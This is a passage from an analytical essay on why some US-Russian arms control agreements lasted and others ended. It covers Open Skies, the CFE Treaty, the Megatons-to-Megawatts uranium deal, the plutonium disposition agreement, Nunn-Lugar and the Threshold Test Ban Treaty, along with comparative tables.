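They added that they knew of no treaty that had stayed in force because Congress insisted on it against a president's wishes.

The third step is the weakest. The lawyers relied heavily on a 2015 Supreme Court case, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, which struck down a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace on their passports. But that law made the president contradict his own policy on who governed Jerusalem, and the justices refused to say that he controls all diplomacy. A four-month delay does not make a president contradict himself, as the Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) points out. A 1986 precedent also weakens their argument.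 Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto that year and ordered the State Department to end an aviation agreement with South Africa, and the executive branch objected but obeyed.

The delay mattered because of the election. If the administration had written to Congress on May 22 and then waited, it could not have given notice until September 19, and the United States would have remained a member until at least March 19, 2021. Biden took office on January 20 and could have canceled the withdrawal with a letter. To obey the law and still leave before the inauguration, the administration would have had to write to Congress by about March 22, 2020.

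Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee told Pompeo that he had broken the law. The Republican chairman of the Senate's committee supported the withdrawal, so Congress as a whole did not fight it, and no court ruled on the question. David Koplow, a Georgetown law professor whose analysis Krepon (2020) published in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, thought that if either house had sued, the Supreme Court would have had to decide the case. He also described a proposal by Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar and former diplomat, for the other members to pause their activities and ignore the American exit until Biden took office, on the ground that it violated American law. The other members showed little sign of interest, and the withdrawal took effect on November 22, 2020.

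### Why Biden did not go back

Biden had condemned the withdrawal in May 2020, and *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) lists him among those who had pressed Trump to stay in the treaty. But on May 27, 2021, Biden's deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, told Russia that the United States would not rejoin. His administration had extended New START that February, which required only Russia's agreement.

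On the usual view, Biden needed a new two-thirds vote to rejoin Open Skies, and the Senate was split evenly between the parties. He might have tried to rejoin without a vote. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued that the Senate's original approval survives a withdrawal, so a later president can usually rejoin alone. No president had tested this argument on a treaty like Open Skies, and Republicans would surely have fought it.

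The United States was also losing the two old planes it used for treaty flights. In July 2020 the Air Force canceled its plan to replace them, and in May and June 2021 it sent both to the aircraft storage yard in Arizona. The treaty allowed members to borrow each other's planes, so this alone did not prevent a return to the treaty.

The Biden administration said it stayed out because of Russia's violations. In April it told allies that rejoining while they continued could "send the wrong message to Russia." When Sherman delivered the decision, the State Department said that Russia had done nothing to return to compliance. Biden had known about the violations when he condemned Trump's exit a year earlier, but he now had to decide whether to rejoin the treaty, not whether to stay in it. Rejoining meant making a new concession to the violator and defending it at home, which was harder than putting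 up with a flawed treaty the country already belonged to. The treaty's benefits went mostly to allies, so few senators had much reason to help him.

Russia was meanwhile preparing to leave. Once the Americans were out, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but NATO countries could still fly over Russia and pass the pictures to Washington. Moscow demanded written guarantees that they would not share the pictures and that Russian planes could still fly over American bases in Europe. The NATO countries dismissed the request. Russia began withdrawing five days before Biden's inauguration, and the Duma approved the law eight days before Sherman's call. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained afterwards that the Americans had been given "a good chance," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Will Not Rejoin Open Skies Treaty* (2021), so Russia might have stopped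 if Biden had acted in his first weeks. Vladimir Putin signed the law on June 7 (Isachenkov, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*, 2021). Russia gave notice on June 18 and left that December.

If Trump had waited the 120 days, Biden would probably have canceled the withdrawal, and Russia would have lost its main reason to leave. The flights would probably still have stopped within a year or so, because European countries and the United States closed their skies to Russian aircraft after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. But the treaty would have remained in place, so the flights could have resumed later.

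The other members have kept the treaty in force among themselves, though without Russia they have little left to observe. Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg quoted in Rammer's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (2021), thought Ukraine's continued membership gave them a good chance of saving it for a time. Ryabkov said in 2021 that Russia's part in the treaty was "closed forever." In November 2026, however, European diplomats told the Financial Times that they were ready to discuss with Russia both reviving Open Skies and limiting missile deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026).

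### The treaty Moscow left first

The United States was the first to leave the Open Skies, ABM and INF treaties, although Russia had cheated on the INF Treaty. Russia was the first to leave the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed in November 1990. The treaty capped tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks, for example. Members exchanged data and inspected each other's bases.

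The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and some of its members later joined NATO, so caps for two alliances made less sense. In 1999 the treaty's members agreed on a new version with a cap for each country. NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia ratified the new version, complained that NATO was stalling, and suspended the original treaty in December 2007, although that treaty, like New START, had no provision for suspension.

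Russia stopped sending data and accepting inspections. The United States and its allies kept meeting their treaty obligations to Russia for almost four years, hoping it would return, but stopped in November 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the United States and its NATO allies then suspended the treaty. Four American presidents, two from each party, kept the United States in the treaty from 2007 to 2023, but none of them could make Russia carry it out. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* reported that Ukraine, another member, has since suspended a 1996 document that put extra limits on weapons in the treaty's flank zone.

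## Uranium and plutonium disposal agreements

The arms treaties of the late Cold War required both countries to destroy missiles and launchers, but not to dispose of the uranium and plutonium from the warheads. Separate agreements covered some of this material. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power plants. The last of it arrived in December 2013 under Barack Obama, the third US president to carry out the deal. Under a 2000 agreement, each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. Neither had begun to do so under the agreement's terms when Russia suspended it in 2016, and Russia formally renounced it in 2025.

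### Turning weapons uranium into reactor fuel

Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the uranium deal in The New York Times in October 1991. The Soviet Union was collapsing, its nuclear industry was short of money, and Western experts doubted that its weapons were secure. George H.W. Bush announced in August 1992 that negotiators had initialed a text (Bush 1992, *Statement on the Russia-United States Agreement on the Disposition of Uranium*). The two governments signed it in February 1993, a month into Bill Clinton's presidency.

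Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that fuels bombs and most reactors. Power plants typically need 4 to 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Enriching uranium takes thousands of centrifuges, but diluting it only takes mixing. Russian plants converted the weapons uranium to a gas and blended it with uranium enriched to 1.5 percent. One tonne at 90 percent and 29 tonnes at 1.5 percent make 30 tonnes at about 4.5 percent, which nobody could use in a bomb without enriching it again.

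Russia insisted on doing the mixing at home because the exact composition of its weapons uranium was secret. The work also kept its enrichment plants busy. Pavlov and Rybachenkov's *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* reports that the Americans measured the flow and enrichment of the gas in three pipes, two leading into the mixing point and one out. *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, noted that the Americans had no access to the plants where Russia took warheads apart. They therefore couldn't confirm that the uranium came from warheads, but they could see that Russia was using up material fit for weapons.

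### Who paid and who profited

The buyer was USEC, a US government corporation that Congress privatized in 1998. It bought the fuel uranium from Tenex, a Russian state company, and resold it to American utilities. The price had two parts, one for the natural uranium that a producer would otherwise have needed and one for the work of enriching it. The governments expected Russia to receive about $12 billion over twenty years, $8 billion of it for enrichment.

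The U.S. and Russian governments' *Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* made US government activities subject to available funds, but allowed Russia to seek money from any private American company if Washington had none. In practice, the utilities' payments covered most of the cost.

Russia earned more than the governments had forecast. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, both former Russian officials, put its total revenue at up to $17 billion, including about $13 billion for the treasury. In 1999, a year after Russia's financial crisis, the deal provided almost 3 percent of the country's federal revenue. The program supplied about a third of the enrichment American utilities needed while it ran, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013).

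USEC profited too, although the governments had agreed in 1993 that neither side would subsidize the other and that the sales should produce no profit or loss. Neff, in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, calculated that USEC made about $30 on each unit of enrichment work until 2000. In 2001 it was paying Russia about $90 a unit and could resell at $105 or more.

### Four disputes over money

The worst dispute was about the natural uranium. The 1996 law that privatized USEC limited how much of it anyone could sell in the United States. Under an amended contract, USEC paid only for the enrichment work and gave Russia title to an equal amount of natural uranium to sell. Russia could sell little of it, because Europe also restricted imports and the world price had fallen below the minimum Moscow would accept. Tenex stopped deliveries for much of 1997 and again in late 1998.

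Congress then provided $325 million to buy the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. On March 24, 1999, the day NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Russia's objections, the two governments signed an agreement in Washington that let Russia take later shipments of natural uranium home. Canadian, French and German companies also got an option to buy that uranium. They used it in November 2001, which gave Russia a buyer through 2013, according to the US Energy Department's timeline (Office of Nuclear Fuel Supply Security's *HEU Agreement*).

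In 1999 USEC threatened to resign as the American buyer unless the government paid it $200 million, because falling prices had cut its expected profits. The Energy Department refused and interviewed possible replacements, and USEC stayed. In May 2000 Tenex halted shipments because a Swiss company with a claim against the Russian government might have persuaded an American court to seize the payments. Clinton issued an executive order protecting the payments, and the shipments resumed.

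The last big dispute was over the price after 2001. In May 2000 USEC proposed paying 12 or 13 percent less than the average of several published prices. The next month it announced that it would close one of the only two American enrichment plants, and in December it filed a trade complaint against its European rivals. Both steps pushed up American prices. Neff estimated that USEC's formula would let it resell Russian enrichment for over 40 percent more than it paid. Russia withheld approval until George W. Bush's administration could review the terms, and in June 2002 the two governments approved a market-based price for 2003 to 2013.

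Neff had designed the deal and disliked how USEC had carried it out, but GAO's auditors also worried about a private company acting for the government. They found that the officials overseeing the agreement still had no plan for replacing USEC if it quit.

The deal also had opponents in Moscow. At a hearing in 1999, the nationalist Alexei Mitrofanov, who chaired a Duma committee, proposed discussing withdrawal. He said Russia was selling its uranium too cheaply and weakening its defenses. Rybachenkov, then at the foreign ministry, replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of weapons uranium by Western estimates, and that the nuclear industry badly needed the money. The Duma rejected the proposal.

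By the end of 1999, Russia was 19 tonnes behind the contract's schedule. It caught up over the following years and passed the halfway mark in August 2005. Russia refused to extend the agreement because it wanted the rest of its surplus uranium for its own reactors. It also had a better arrangement under a 2008 deal, which let Tenex sell directly to American utilities from 2014, without USEC. By early 2013, Tenex had signed contracts worth about $6 billion.

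### Plutonium nobody wanted to buy

Plutonium cannot be made safe by dilution as weapons uranium can, because nearly any blend of its isotopes can be made to explode, and chemists can separate it from uranium. The 2000 agreement relied mainly on burning it in reactors as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, which leaves the remaining plutonium inside intensely radioactive spent fuel. The United States could also mix part of its share with highly radioactive waste. Mixed-oxide fuel costs more to make than ordinary fuel even when the plutonium is free, so utilities had no reason to pay for the program. The governments had to fund it themselves and build the fuel factories first.

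Russia's part stalled over money, liability and technical plans. A 2010 protocol let Russia burn its plutonium in fast-neutron reactors, which it wanted for its own energy program, and capped American aid at $400 million. It also committed the United States to disposing of its plutonium only as mixed-oxide fuel. The State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010) contains the text. Both countries were to start in 2018 and dispose of at least 1.3 tonnes a year. At that rate, the work would have taken 26 years, until about 2044. Each side's work depended on yearly appropriations, and the agreement had no withdrawal clause.

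The American factory, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, was supposed to open in 2016. By then its cost had grown so much that the Obama administration wanted to cancel it. The Energy Department proposed to dilute the plutonium with an inert material and bury it instead. It said this would be decades faster and save tens of billions of dollars. Members of Congress from South Carolina led a successful effort to keep the factory's funding.

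The agreement allowed other disposal methods only if both countries agreed in writing. Russia objected that burial would leave the plutonium weapons-grade and that the Americans could dig it up again. The Energy Department replied that recovering it would be prohibitively difficult and expensive. *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016) reports that formal talks on the new method had not started because Moscow was waiting to see whether Congress would force the administration to finish the factory. The United States had not yet broken the agreement by burying any of the 34 tonnes, but it had announced its preferred method before asking Russia to accept it.

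### Suspension and denunciation

Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement by decree on October 3, 2016, hours before Washington broke off talks with Russia on the Syrian civil war. He cited unfriendly American actions and the United States' inability to meet its obligations. Russia's parliament passed a law that month setting the terms for Russia's return. Washington would have to lift its sanctions, compensate Russia for the damage they had done, repeal two laws on Russia and Ukraine, and cut its forces in countries that had joined NATO since September 2000. The only condition about plutonium was that Washington present a clear plan to dispose of it irreversibly.

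The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* called Russia's list of conditions for resuming the agreement "wide-ranging and unlikely." Russia was probably using the agreement to protest against American policy in general, and the trouble at Savannah River meant that it gave up little by doing so. Russia could go on burning plutonium in its own reactors, while the United States could not show that it would ever start. The Trump administration canceled the Savannah River factory in 2018.

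The agreement stayed suspended for nine years. The Duma voted to denounce it on October 8, 2025, and Putin signed the law on October 27. The agreement had no withdrawal clause, so the government relied on the Vienna Convention's rule about a fundamental change of circumstances. Washington had met none of the 2016 conditions, according to an official note quoted in Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025).

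Interfax says that the US–Russian plutonium disposition agreement took effect in July 2011. *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, says it never did, because Moscow did not officially publish the law ratifying it. This made little practical difference, since both governments had agreed to apply the agreement provisionally from signature. The panel notes that Putin's 2016 decree also barred any military use of Russia's 34 tonnes of plutonium, and that the 2025 withdrawal law did not revoke this ban.

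The United States changed its disposal method again in May 2025, when Donald Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop most dilution and burial. The department is negotiating with five companies that could turn nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium into reactor fuel at their own expense (Department of Energy, 2026). Using the plutonium as fuel is closer to what Russia had demanded, but no agreement now requires it. Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that experts warn the plan is risky and that the United States has no reactors running on mixed-oxide fuel.

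### Nunn–Lugar

The United States also paid Russia directly to secure and destroy weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar wrote the 1991 law that created the program, and a 1992 "umbrella" agreement set the terms for American money and contractors in Russia. The program helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. The agreement ran for seven years at a time, and the two governments renewed it in 1999 and 2006.

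In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement again. Moscow said it could do the work itself, but its main concern seemed to be that Americans funded and ran the program, according to Physics Today's *Russia ends partnership with the US in weapons reduction pact* (2012). Russia's economy had recovered since the 1990s, and the donor–recipient arrangement irritated Russian nationalists, according to Arms Control Today. Congress was still funding the program, so a lack of American money did not end it.

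The agreement expired on June 17, 2013. Three days earlier, the two governments had signed a narrower replacement that left out Russia's Defense Ministry. In December 2014, after a year of conflict over Ukraine, Russia ended most of the remaining work. Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) reported that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, told American officials at a meeting in Moscow that it would accept no more help with security at its sites.

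### What the money changed

The uranium and plutonium agreements were both executive agreements, so their legal form cannot explain their different outcomes. Exit rules cannot explain them either, because the uranium deal lasted even though either country could have left it on a year's notice.

| | Uranium, 1993 | Plutonium, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 500 tonnes, all Russian | 34 tonnes each |
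| Factories | Russia already had them | Both countries had to build them |
| Main source of money | American utilities | Government budgets |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice | No withdrawal clause |
| Planned end | When Russia had delivered everything | When both had disposed of everything |

The uranium payments gave people on both sides a reason to defend the deal. Russian nuclear officials argued for it in the Duma, and American utilities wanted the fuel. Commercial disputes also caused most of the deal's troubles, including the halted deliveries and USEC's threat to quit. But the two sides could settle price disputes by paying more or finding another buyer, which would not have settled Russia's 2016 demands. After Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008, Bush withdrew a separate nuclear cooperation agreement from Congress, but the uranium shipments continued.

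Nunn–Lugar shows that money is not enough to sustain an agreement if one side receives it as aid. Russia earned the uranium payments as a seller, so it had no reason to be embarrassed by them.

Yearly budgets hurt the plutonium agreement because Congress kept funding the factory while the administration tried to close it, so Russia could not tell which American policy to base its negotiations on. The uranium deal needed a large sum from Congress only once, in 1998, when a halt in deliveries had made the consequences of refusing clear.

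The uranium agreement also permanently removed some weapons material with each shipment, so if either side had quit in 2005, half of the 500 tonnes would still have been eliminated. The plutonium agreement would have disposed of no plutonium until both countries had spent years building the necessary facilities.

The last shipment under the uranium deal arrived about three months before Russia annexed Crimea. Had the deal still been running, it would probably have survived a few more years. American utilities kept buying Russian enriched uranium after 2014 and even after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Congress did not ban the imports until 2024, and it allowed waivers through 2027 for utilities that could not find another supplier.

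## How the lasting agreements differ from the ended ones

The uranium and plutonium deals are easy to compare because they were so alike. Most of the other agreements differ from one another in several ways at once, so it is easy to credit the wrong difference for an agreement's survival.

The table compares ten agreements. The first five are still in force or ended as planned. One of them, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, limits the size of underground nuclear tests. The last three columns are judgments, and another reader might fill in a few cells differently.

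| Agreement | Limits weapons? | Legal form | Term | Who runs it | Checks | Exposure to new technology | Exposure to third countries | Visibility in US politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | No | Executive | No end date | Duty operators | None | Low | None | Low |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No | Executive | 3 years, automatic renewal | The two navies | Captains' reports | Low | Low | Low |
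| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Size of tests | Treaty | 5 years, automatic renewal | Consultative commission | Seismic stations, measurement on site | Low | Some (China) | Low until 2025 |
| Launch notices, 1988 | No | Executive | No end date | Risk reduction centers | Each side's radars and satellites | Low | Low | Low |
| Uranium purchase, 1993 | Removes material | Executive | 20 years | Two companies | Monitors at plants | Low | Low | Low |
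| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Treaty | Unlimited | Consultative commission | Satellites | High | High (North Korea) | High |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Treaty | Unlimited | Consultative commission | Inspections until 2001 | Some | High (China) | High |
| Open Skies, 1992 | No | Treaty | Unlimited | Consultative commission | The flights themselves | High (satellites) | Some (Georgia) | High by 2019 |
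| Plutonium disposal, 2000 | Removes material | Executive | No end date | Energy agencies | Never began | Low | Low | High in South Carolina |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Treaty | 10 years, one extension | Consultative commission | Inspections, data | Some | High (China) | High |

Several of these features occur together because American law requires agreements that limit weapons to go to Congress. A Senate vote brings hearings and speeches, which give later candidates a well-known agreement to campaign against. Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II, but no presidential candidate has campaigned against agreements to give notice of missile launches. The table therefore can't show whether an agreement's subject, legal form or fame did the most to harm its chances of lasting.

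The column on checks is also misleading. Negotiators added inspections where a party had a reason to cheat, so the agreements with inspections were mostly ones that were already hard to keep. This helps explain why most of them ended, while the hotline has lasted 63 years without inspectors. Inspections did give Russia a way to withhold cooperation without adding warheads, as when it stopped New START inspections in August 2022.

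New technology did the most harm to agreements that banned particular kinds of equipment. The ABM Treaty classified missile defenses by where they were based and what they could intercept, so space-based lasers and faster interceptors each led to a legal dispute. The hotline's documents also named equipment, but the two governments have replaced it four times while keeping the same promise to deliver messages, partly because new communications equipment threatened neither side.

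China's growing arsenal similarly made the limits harder to sustain. A ceiling on American warheads is a greater disadvantage for Washington if Beijing is adding its own. A launch notice from Moscow is just as useful whatever Beijing does. On July 6, 2026, China tested a submarine-launched missile and reportedly gave the United States little warning, according to the Congressional Research Service. The test gave Washington no reason to stop exchanging launch notices with Russia.

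### Matched pairs

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, on the same day as the Interim Agreement, which had a five-year term. The Interim Agreement expired under Jimmy Carter, even though he wanted to keep its limits, and the ABM Treaty lasted 25 years longer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the ABM Treaty banned defenses that neither country could then build well, while the Interim Agreement froze unequal numbers that many in Congress resented. Still, the ABM Treaty stayed in force until a president chose to withdraw from it.

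The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile each violated a treaty, but Moscow gave up only the radar. The treaties' wording explains little of this difference. Moscow refused to dismantle the radar unconditionally in 1988 and agreed to do so in 1989, though the ABM Treaty's text had not changed. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed because he wanted a new treaty on long-range weapons, while Barack Obama had nothing comparable to offer Vladimir Putin in exchange for the missile.

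The two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988, but the Joint Data Exchange Center never opened, even though relations were arguably warmer when Bill Clinton and Putin planned it in 2000 than when Reagan and Gorbachev set up the earlier centers. The joint center required more trust because it would have put both countries' staff in one building.

Two yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement help to show why it matters who is in charge. In 1980 the American delegates themselves turned down the entertainment, and the meeting went ahead with hardly any social events. The 1985 meeting was planned to be just as plain, but this time Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had canceled the entertainment over the Navy's protests, which made it a public rebuke, and the Soviets stayed away.

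### Hard cases for the obvious rule

In most of the table, agreements on communication lasted and limits on weapons did not, but Open Skies ended even though it limited no weapons. Other channels have been just as fragile. Joe Biden's government held three meetings with Russia on strategic stability and broke off the talks after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The United States and China discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan (Arms Control Today). Talks like these are easy to stop in protest because senior officials have to agree to meet, whereas launch notices go out from a duty desk and stopping them would take a special order.

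Some limits have also lasted. The United States has belonged since 1963 to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bars nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That treaty has many members, so the Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the best test of the rule. It is a bilateral limit on nuclear weapons activity that the Senate approved, and it is still in force.

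### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In March 1974 Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in principle to ban underground tests above a size they had yet to choose. Moscow wanted to ban all tests, but Washington doubted that it could detect cheating and wanted to keep checking its own warheads. Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American team, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the team flew to Moscow for "a few days" of technical discussions and stayed five weeks. Scientists from both sides argued their points at the blackboard during formal meetings. The negotiators left the limit to Nixon and Brezhnev, who chose 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and signed the treaty on July 3, 1974.

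The 150-kiloton limit stopped larger tests that both countries had been holding. Between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union held at least 24 tests above the limit and the United States at least 13.

The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosives for engineering, such as excavation and putting out oil-well fires. No one could be sure whether an explosion was for a canal or a warhead, so the negotiators made the rule depend on place. Any explosion inside a declared test site counts as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere comes under a companion treaty, signed in 1976, which limits each one to the same 150 kilotons. Both countries soon lost interest in large engineering explosions, and the companion treaty went practically unused. But because the rule depended on place, they avoided a dispute over purpose like the later one over whether a naval launcher on land in Romania broke the INF Treaty.

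The Threshold Test Ban Treaty has a five-year term that renews automatically unless one party gives notice at least six months before it ends. Either party can also use the usual withdrawal clause. Negotiators knew that nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, so they agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations but could be a subject for consultations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

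#### Fourteen years without ratification

Gerald Ford's administration waited for the companion treaty before asking the Senate to approve the first. Its 1976 fact sheet, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, called the first treaty incomplete without the second. The Senate did not approve either until 1990, but in the meantime each government announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit.

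This left the limit without its checks, because the two sides had agreed to exchange data on the rock at their test sites and the yields of past explosions only after ratification. American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from distant seismic signals. The rock at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, was harder than Nevada's and absorbed less of the blast, so the explosions looked bigger than they were. British seismologists corrected for this better and got lower estimates.

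American critics accused Moscow of cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* used the treaty to show what happens when a government signs before settling verification. The critics were right that signing came first, but they probably overstated the scale of Soviet cheating. Experts eventually accepted the British method. Decades later, Ifft wrote that he still did not know whether the Soviets had ever exceeded the limit, or how often the Americans had done so by accident.

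In 1986 Gorbachev was pressing for a total ban on nuclear tests. Reagan offered to move toward one in steps if Moscow first helped fix the treaty's verification. The solution was to measure the explosion from close by. The visiting team lowers a coaxial cable into a hole beside the bomb's shaft. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels, and the speed of the crushing along the cable gives the yield. A Soviet team tried this in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and an American team did the same in Kazakhstan four weeks later.

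The new protocol, finished in June 1990, lets each country take such measurements at any test the other plans above 50 kilotons and inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. The treaty took effect on December 11, 1990. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty because Gorbachev declared a moratorium in 1991.

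The 1974 treaty is a third example of an alleged violation, alongside the radar and the missile. The two governments settled much of this dispute by letting each other measure their nuclear tests. That was easier than in the INF dispute because neither side had to reveal how its spies got their information.

#### The testing dispute of 2025 and 2026

On October 30, 2025, Donald Trump said the United States would resume nuclear testing because other countries were doing so. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests were "non-critical explosions," meaning they would not set off a nuclear blast, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*. Putin ordered officials to prepare options for Russia, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), a paper by American, German and Russian arms control experts.

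The Threshold Test Ban Treaty renewed for the seventh time on December 11, 2025, six weeks after Trump's announcement on nuclear testing. It renews automatically unless either government gives notice, and neither had done so by the June deadline. New START expired eight weeks later because it needed a new decision to continue. Both were ratified treaties on nuclear weapons, and the same two presidents were in office. The renewal terms don't explain everything, since Trump's advisers wanted more than the 1,550 deployed warheads New START allowed but had no known plans for a test above the other treaty's 150-kiloton limit.

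The accusations have continued. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said that Trump was prepared to resume testing because of Russian and Chinese violations, The Washington Times (2026) reported. That month he and a colleague accused China of a secret nuclear test (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). Russia and China both deny testing (Lederer (2026), *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On September 24 Russia's foreign ministry called American statements about starting test preparations a threat to the existing moratorium, RIA Novosti reported. Six days later the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada, meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)).

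The accusations against Russia concern explosions far below the treaty's limit, which is equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. American officials say that a moratorium should rule out any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Russia apparently counts an explosion as a nuclear test only if it yields the equivalent of a ton of TNT or more (Schneider, 2025, *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*).

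The treaty still bears on the dispute because it requires each country to give notice of its tests. Its protocol defines an explosion as the release of nuclear energy from the canister holding the device, so a blast that stays inside a steel container needs no notice. In 2020 the State Department said Russia might be letting energy out of the container without giving notice, which would raise doubts about its compliance.

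The other way would matter only if testing resumed. If a country holds no test above 50 kilotons in a year, the other country may still measure one of its largest tests that year. So if the United States set off even a small nuclear device in Nevada, Russia could claim the right to send a team there with cables to measure the explosion. It would be odd for the United States to honor that right while refusing to keep New START's limits. Ifft also doubted that either side had the equipment and trained people ready.

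Schneider wants the United States to resume nuclear testing. His evidence about Russia is stronger than many of his opponents admit. Biden's State Department, like Trump's, found that Russia had not kept to zero yield, and in 1999 a Russian atomic energy minister openly defended tiny nuclear experiments. But the intelligence is secret, and the findings on China are less firm. His remedy is harder to defend, because China would probably learn the most if everyone resumed testing. It has held only 45 tests, while the United States has held 1,054 and has more data than any other country.

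### Limits kept without ratification

Governments have often observed nuclear limits that were not legally in force. They kept to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests for fourteen years and to SALT II for about seven. Reagan inherited both and accused Moscow of violating both, but in 1986 he dropped SALT II and offered to fix the test treaty. He probably treated them differently because SALT II was forcing him to give up weapons, while the test limit restricted him little, since American laboratories could develop warheads below it.

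The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, has never taken effect. The Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most of the nuclear powers have still held no declared test since the 1990s. Yet this moratorium, like the 150-kiloton limit before 1990, is not backed by a treaty in force and so has no on-site inspections. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that monitors for tests, pointed out in the Deep Cuts paper that inspections could settle accusations about small explosions, but only once the treaty is in force. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, cites small tests that he says went undetected as proof that the treaty is "basically a fig leaf," according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. The Senate's vote is partly responsible for the problem he criticizes,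 because it helped keep the inspections from taking effect.

An unratified limit can last a long time if neither side badly wants to exceed it. It is hard to sustain when one side suspects the other of cheating, because verification measures usually come with ratified agreements.

### Endings in Washington and endings in Moscow

Reagan, George W. Bush and Trump made every American decision to abandon an agreement that Russia had not already left. All three were Republicans, none had signed an agreement he abandoned, and each wanted a weapon or a defense that some of these agreements forbade. Democratic presidents mostly let agreements lapse. The Interim Agreement expired under Carter and START I under Obama, and Biden chose not to return to Open Skies.

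A change of leader explains none of the Russian exits since 2002, because Putin has been president or prime minister throughout. He extended New START in February 2021 and suspended it two years later. Two of Russia's exits followed American withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and Open Skies. Others followed quarrels over NATO, sanctions or Ukraine. Russia has also tended to suspend agreements, as it did with the conventional forces treaty, the plutonium deal and New START. Suspension frees Russia from its obligations at once and lets it bargain over resuming them, as it did with the plutonium deal in 2016.

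Some agreements ended because of actions by both governments. Russia violated the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew from it. Russia also ended inspections under New START, and Trump then let the treaty's limits lapse.

Automatic renewal, or a law requiring Congress to approve a withdrawal, could slow an American president who wants to leave an agreement or doesn't much care about it, but neither would have stopped Putin. The agreements he has kept are ones Russia gains from, such as the uranium sales and the notices of American missile launches.

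### Lasting and being worth having

A skeptic could argue that the surviving agreements lasted only because they changed nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) similarly notes that the limits in Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned forces much. If so, even the impressive treaties required less than they seemed to.

The agreements vary in how much they have constrained the two countries. The hotline does not limit weapons, and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests has no effect on a country that isn't testing. But the limit did end the large tests of the early 1970s, and the INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, many of them newly deployed.

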